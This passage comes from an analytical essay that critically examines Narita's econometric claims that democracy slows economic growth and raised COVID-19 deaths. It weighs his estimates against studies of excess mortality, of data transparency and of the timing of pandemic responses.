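For 2001–2020 alone, the estimated long-run effect is −2.1%, with a standard error of 6.7, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a 15% loss to an 11% gain. Narita calls the result inconclusive but adds that the effect may have weakened since 2000. The shorter period has only a third as many observations, and models of this kind tend to underestimate how long gains last when they cover few years. Here the γ terms add up to only 0.887, so the formula multiplies β by about 9 instead of 25. The smaller multiplier cannot be the whole explanation for the lower estimate, because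 β also fell to about zero.

The two approaches can both be right, because countries might gain from becoming democratic while established democracies grow slowly for other reasons. Narita writes that his main result neither confirms nor contradicts *Democracy Does Cause Growth*. But a country could escape his "political tax" only by becoming less democratic, so evidence from countries that become more or less democratic bears more directly on the book's claim than a comparison of the United States with China. In the research Tudor surveys, income per head falls by 1.5% to 2% on average when a democracy breaks down, and the loss grows to between 4% and 6% after two decades.

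Narita also tried to use his own instruments to study changes in democracy. They barely predict which countries became more democratic after 2000, and most of the F-statistics for that period are below 1. The resulting growth estimates range from −340 to +607, and he draws no causal conclusion from them.

Later work mostly supports the finding that democratisation helps growth. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) re-estimates the model for 148 countries and gets very similar effects, though they are less statistically significant in some versions. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) finds that the early gains overlap with changes in countries' international alignment, and that a separate benefit of democracy emerges more gradually. If democratisation takes decades to help growth, a study that starts in 2001 will miss much of the benefit.

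*Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) compares neighbouring Benin and Togo from 1960 to 2018, making it one of the few comparisons to reach well into this century. Neither country was consistently richer until Benin began to democratise in 1990, after which Benin became clearly richer. This is only one counterexample to the idea that democracy now holds countries back.

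Tudor counted fifteen peer-reviewed global studies from the past decade. Thirteen found clear benefits of democracy for growth, two found benefits only under certain conditions or through indirect channels, and none found harm. However, she counted only studies that covered at least thirty years, so Narita's, which covers nineteen, could not have qualified. Neither her count nor the survey of 188 papers that Higashijima cites settles whether the relationship between democracy and growth changed around 2000.

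### Did the effect begin in 2000?

Narita applies his method to earlier decades to show that democracy's effect changed. He reports no significant harm from democracy in 1981–2000. For each decade, the table gives the median of his five estimates, then the estimate that uses all the instruments together and controls for income per head.

| Period | Median of five estimates | All instruments, controlling for income per head |
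|---|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | −0.7 | +0.9 (0.3) |
| 1991–2000 | −0.9 | −1.7 (0.8) |
| 2001–2010 | −2.6 | −2.2 (0.5) |
| 2011–2019 | −1.7 | −1.7 (0.3) |

The estimates become more negative after 2000, but they were already negative in 1991–2000. The estimate for that decade was −1.6 using settler mortality and −1.2 using population density, each with a standard error of 0.5. Both are statistically significant, contrary to Narita's description. With income controlled for, the sign changes between the 1980s and the 1990s, a decade too early for the book's account.

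The financial crisis, the most obvious event to blame in the 2000s, widened the gap, but the gap existed before and after it. The crisis started in the United States and hit rich countries hard, so Narita checks its effect by splitting the period. The median estimate is −2.3 for 2001–2007, −3.3 for 2008–2009 and −1.7 for 2010–2019.

The timing is a bigger problem for the book's theory that the internet and social media broke democracy. Facebook opened to the general public only in 2006, and smartphones spread mainly in the 2010s. If social media were the cause, the effect should have grown in that decade, but it shrank by about a third. A peak in the 2000s fits better with high resource prices and the fastest years of China's boom.

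Tudor does mention one study with a result like Narita's. Hosein Mohammadi, Flavio Boccia and Amirhossein Tohidi (2023) examined several dozen mostly rich OECD countries over thirty years and found that democracy reduced growth. They attribute this to a recent decline in the quality of democracy. Their explanation resembles Narita's 2025 argument about populism and polarisation, but it suggests repairing democratic institutions, whereas Narita proposes in the book to replace elections.

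The gap persisted after 2019, at least in the GDP-weighted data. For 2020–2022, Narita's median estimate is −0.9 points a year, about half the figure for the 2010s. But growth in those years depended heavily on pandemic lockdowns and on how quickly economies reopened.

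## Did democracy cost lives and output in the COVID-19 pandemic?

Narita and Sudo studied the pandemic before they studied growth. In April 2021 they published the first version of *Curse of Democracy*, subtitled "Evidence from 2020", through RIETI, a research institute tied to the Japanese government. They opened by noting that in 2020 the American economy shrank by 3.5% while China's grew by 2.3%, and that the United States reported more than 300 times as many COVID-19 deaths per million people as China did.

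They then looked for the same pattern across 175 countries. They measured democracy with an index of political rights and civil liberties from Freedom House, an American organisation. Indonesia is one standard deviation above Iraq on this index, and France is one above Indonesia. On average, a country one standard deviation more democratic than another lost 2.3 percentage points more of its GDP and reported 264 more deaths per million. The average country reported 285 deaths per million.

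The differences grew to 3.1 points of GDP and 441 deaths with settler mortality as the instrument. Narita and Sudo wrote that their other instruments gave between 297 and 441 deaths, but this range omits two of the five sets of instruments. Legal origin gave 550 deaths (standard error 336) and population density gave 1,035 (standard error 1,051). Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, though both are after controlling for climate, crowding, age and diabetes.

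By September, Narita and Sudo had switched to the electoral democracy index and added growth figures for 2001–2019. In *The Curse of Democracy* (2021), they estimated that one standard deviation more democracy caused 350 more reported deaths per million in 2020, when the average was 297, and lowered that year's growth by 1.8 percentage points. These results are more consistent than those for 2001–2019. All five sets of instruments give a clear effect on both deaths and output, and adding controls barely changes the estimates for deaths.

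The United States and China are three standard deviations apart in democracy, so the estimate implies about 1,050 more deaths per million in the United States, close to the actual difference in reported deaths. The estimate fits other democracies much less well. Belgium reported 1,685 deaths per million, the most in the data, but Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand each reported fewer than 40.

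### Weaker rules, but not later ones

To see how democracy might have raised deaths, Narita and Sudo looked at the rules in force on the day each country confirmed its tenth case. They used the Containment Health Index, in which Oxford researchers scored governments from 0 to 100 on 13 kinds of measure, including school closures, travel restrictions, testing and contact tracing. One standard deviation more democracy lowered the score by 0.4 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the average score, and lowered the share of the 13 measures that a government had introduced by about 9 percentage points.

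In all ten of Narita and Sudo's estimates, however, democracies took their first measure sooner after the tenth case, by one to five days. The difference is unclear without controls, but with them it is clear for four of the five sets of instruments. In the April version, democracies acted sooner in eight of the ten estimates.

This contradicts the popular view that democracies respond slowly. Narita and Sudo quote the columnist Paul Krugman, who blamed America's failure on a "catastrophically slow and inadequate" response. Their results support "inadequate" but not "slow". The results are also hard to reconcile with the book's argument that democratic governments react too late because they wait for the public to become alarmed.

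The speed metric is crude, though, because it counts a public information campaign as a first measure, just like a border closure. The average country took its first measure 42 days before its tenth case. A government that put out health advice in January and closed schools in late March would count as fast. Democracies may have adopted mild measures early but strict ones late.

Countries also reached their tenth case at different times. Those with many travellers and plenty of tests reached it early, before most of the world had closed anything, while others had weeks to copy their neighbours. Weak rules at the tenth case could therefore reflect an early outbreak rather than a political system. Narita and Sudo answer much of this objection by reporting similar results for the average score over all of 2020.

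In another analysis, they estimated that democracy caused 363 extra deaths per million and that weaker rules account for 254 of them. But the standard error on the 254 is 173, so the true share could be anything from none to all. Speed, which they consider less important, accounts for 272, with a standard error of 702. These estimates are too imprecise to show which channel mattered.

In the April version they suggested that the rules were weaker because politicians avoid unpopular measures and because democracies often lack the legal power to enforce a lockdown. Only the first reason matches the book's complaint that politicians follow public opinion too closely. The second applied to Japan, where the government could only ask people to stay at home in 2020, yet Japan had one of the lowest reported death rates of any rich country.

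### Reported deaths and excess deaths

All these estimates use reported deaths, the ones a government officially attributes to COVID-19. Neumayer and Plümper (2022) note in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?* that governments count these deaths differently. Some count only people who had tested positive, so a country that tests little will miss many deaths. Others count only people who died in hospital. A government can also invent a low number. Belarus never reported more than 11 deaths in a day before 18 August 2021, and Neumayer and Plümper consider its figures plainly fabricated.

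Excess deaths avoid the question of what each person died of:

excess deaths = deaths from all causes − deaths expected in normal times

The result includes people who died because hospitals were full or they were afraid to go. It also subtracts deaths that the pandemic prevented, such as those from influenza, which social distancing almost eliminated. Excess deaths are harder to hide, although Turkey did so by no longer publishing its total number of deaths.

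Instrumental variables do not solve the reporting problem. If democratic governments test more and conceal less, former colonies where few settlers died would report more COVID-19 deaths even if the virus killed equally many people everywhere. The method would correctly show that democracy raises *reported* deaths, but not whether it raises actual deaths.

Narita and Sudo warned that misreporting might distort their result, and repeated the analysis with excess deaths. The table shows both sets of estimates for 2020, without controls. Each estimate is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in democracy on deaths per million, with its standard error in brackets.

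| Instrument set | Reported deaths | Excess deaths | Countries with excess-death data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settler mortality | +350 (75) | −774 (945) | 19 |
| Population density | +349 (71) | −889 (842) | 19 |
| British legal origin | +298 (80) | −177 (782) | 20 |
| European languages | +438 (134) | +1,170 (1,408) | 53 |
| Crops and minerals | +279 (68) | −134 (362) | 52 |

Four of the five estimates for excess deaths are negative, which would mean that democracy saved lives, but none is clearly different from zero. Narita and Sudo called them too imprecise to support a conclusion. Their only statistically significant estimate for excess deaths, an increase of 1,931 per million, deserves little weight because it uses 15 instruments and six controls on just 18 countries. New Zealand, a democracy, had the lowest excess mortality in their data, with 435 fewer deaths per million than expected.

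So when the book came out in July 2022, Narita had evidence that democracies *reported* more deaths, but not that more people died in them.

Susumu Annaka, the political scientist who worked with Higashijima on infant mortality, had already argued that reporting explains the difference. *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases* (Annaka, 2021) compared 108 countries using deaths reported up to 12 December 2020. He measured transparency with an index based on how often governments fail to supply economic and social statistics to the World Bank. Reported deaths were correlated with democracy, at 0.38 or 0.48 depending on the democracy index, but more strongly with transparency, at 0.65.

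Annaka then put both democracy and transparency into one regression, with controls such as income, age, testing and the quality of the civil service. Democracy no longer had a statistically significant effect in any of his four models, while transparency did in all four. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of transparency raised reported deaths by about 36%. He concluded that manipulated data, rather than better government, probably explain the low death rates of autocracies.

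His test has a weakness, because he also controls for the number of confirmed cases. If weak rules in democracies let more people catch the virus, comparing countries with equal numbers of cases would hide the resulting deaths. A statistically insignificant result can also be consistent with a real difference. In one of his models, the most democratic countries still report about twice as many deaths as the least democratic, but with a wide margin of error.

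Annaka does not mention Narita in the text of the article. He argues against a wider group of researchers who hold what he calls the "efficient autocracy" view. He went further in a lecture at the Science Council of Japan in March 2022, four months before the book came out. He said that analyses of excess deaths suggest democracies may even have had fewer deaths, and he warned against hastily praising governments for using force or restricting freedom. The published summary of the lecture contains no figures or opponents' names.

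### The 2025 estimate

In his 2025 paper, Narita replaced reported deaths with excess deaths and extended the period to the end of 2022. His median estimate is that one standard deviation more democracy caused 22.4 more excess deaths per 100,000 people (standard error 8.1), or 224 per million, about a quarter of the average. He labels the variable a mean, so it is probably an annual figure, and the total over three years would then be about three times as large.

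This is much better evidence than he had in 2022, because governments can't lower the figure just by attributing deaths to something else. But the excess-death figures come from *The Economist*, which could find data on total deaths for only 84 of the 156 countries with at least a million people and used a machine-learning model to estimate the rest. According to *Covid-19 death tallies*, an account of the method, the model draws on 121 indicators, including age structure, diagnosed cases and people's movements. Where a country lacked an indicator, the modellers filled the gap with an average from neighbouring or similar countries.

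The model uses patterns in countries that publish death data to estimate deaths in those that don't. Secretive governments may also under-record cases, which could lead the model to underestimate deaths in their countries. Neumayer and Plümper make a similar criticism of the World Health Organization's model, which uses official COVID-19 deaths as a predictor. If any of the 121 indicators measured democracy itself, the estimates for countries without data would already contain an assumed link between democracy and deaths, making Narita's test partly circular.

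China matters most here. It does not publish monthly national death counts, so its excess deaths are especially uncertain, and the GDP weighting gives it more influence than any country except the United States. The end date also favours China, which lifted most of its controls in early December 2022, only weeks before Narita's data end on 31 December. Chinese authorities reported that daily deaths in hospital peaked on 4 January 2023. The data include nearly three years in which strict controls kept deaths low, but only the beginning of the wave that followed. Including another few months would probably have reduced the estimated harm from democracy.

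### What other studies of excess deaths find

Neumayer and Plümper compared reported and excess deaths month by month from March 2020 to December 2021, mainly in 93 countries that published total deaths. With other factors held constant, countries at the top of a democracy scale had 4.5 more reported deaths per 100,000 people a month than countries at the bottom, but 10.7 fewer excess deaths. The difference in excess deaths is only marginally significant, and is smaller and unclear in a sample of 158 countries that includes modelled figures. The difference between the results for reported and excess deaths is clear in both samples. They estimate that the most autocratic countries left 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people a month out of their reported deaths than the most democratic ones did.

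Like Annaka, they control for recorded infections, which could hide the harm done by weak rules. This control could also make autocracies look worse than they were, because if a government records too few infections, its excess deaths will seem high for the size of its outbreak. Their study is therefore stronger evidence that autocracies under-reported deaths than that democracies handled the virus better.

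Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoid this problem because they do not control for infections. They studied 80 countries in 2020 using a 0-to-10 democracy index. After controlling for income, health spending, age, obesity, temperature and globalisation, they found that each additional point was associated with 222 fewer excess deaths per million. A one-standard-deviation increase of 1.9 points therefore corresponds to about 420 fewer excess deaths per million, compared with Narita and Sudo's 350 more reported deaths in the same year.

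The association with deaths differed across parts of the index, which matters for Narita's attack on elections. Each additional point for political culture, which includes public support for democracy, was associated with 327 fewer deaths per million, compared with 203 fewer for how well the government functions and 76 fewer for free and competitive elections. The association for elections was the weakest of the three, but still favourable.

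These results are correlations, not causal estimates. Only 10 of the 80 countries were authoritarian, so the study mostly compares stronger democracies with weaker ones. The scores are also from 2020, when most countries' scores fell, and a country's handling of the pandemic could have affected its score.

Other results depend on which countries researchers compare. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research, includes a study of 185 countries in which democracy reduced the spread of the virus in rich countries but increased it in poor ones.

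How the studies weight countries may explain part of their disagreement with Narita. The United States, whose death toll was high for a rich country, has about a quarter of the total weight in his pandemic estimates. Martín-Martín and colleagues give it the same weight as New Zealand. The studies also cover different periods, and the two that find fewer excess deaths in democracies end before 2022, when several countries that had kept the virus out let it in. The evidence does not establish that democracy cost lives, and most of the studies that use published death counts suggest the opposite.

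### The loss of output

The evidence on output is more consistent. Narita's 2025 estimates of democracy's effect on average growth in 2020–2022 range from −0.7 to −1.0 percentage points a year, with a median of −0.9. All five are statistically significant and remain so when he adds controls.

But democracies were already growing more slowly before the pandemic, so most of the gap in 2020 was not new. In the 2021 paper, the median estimate of democracy's effect on growth is −1.4 points a year for 2011–2019 and about −1.8 for 2020. Narita and Sudo also find a negative effect when they compare each country's growth in 2020 with its own growth in 2019, which suggests that the first year of the pandemic widened the gap. Over 2020–2022, however, the gap is smaller than in the 2010s, probably because the economies that shrank most in 2020 had more output to recover.

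Narita's pandemic figures do not fit his suggestion that democracies may accept slower growth in return for more equality. In 2020–2022, a one-standard-deviation increase in democracy made the richest 1%'s share of income grow 0.5 points a year faster, whereas in the previous two decades it had slowed that growth. It also made life satisfaction grow 1.6 points a year more slowly. Emissions and energy use grew more slowly in democracies, as they had before the pandemic.
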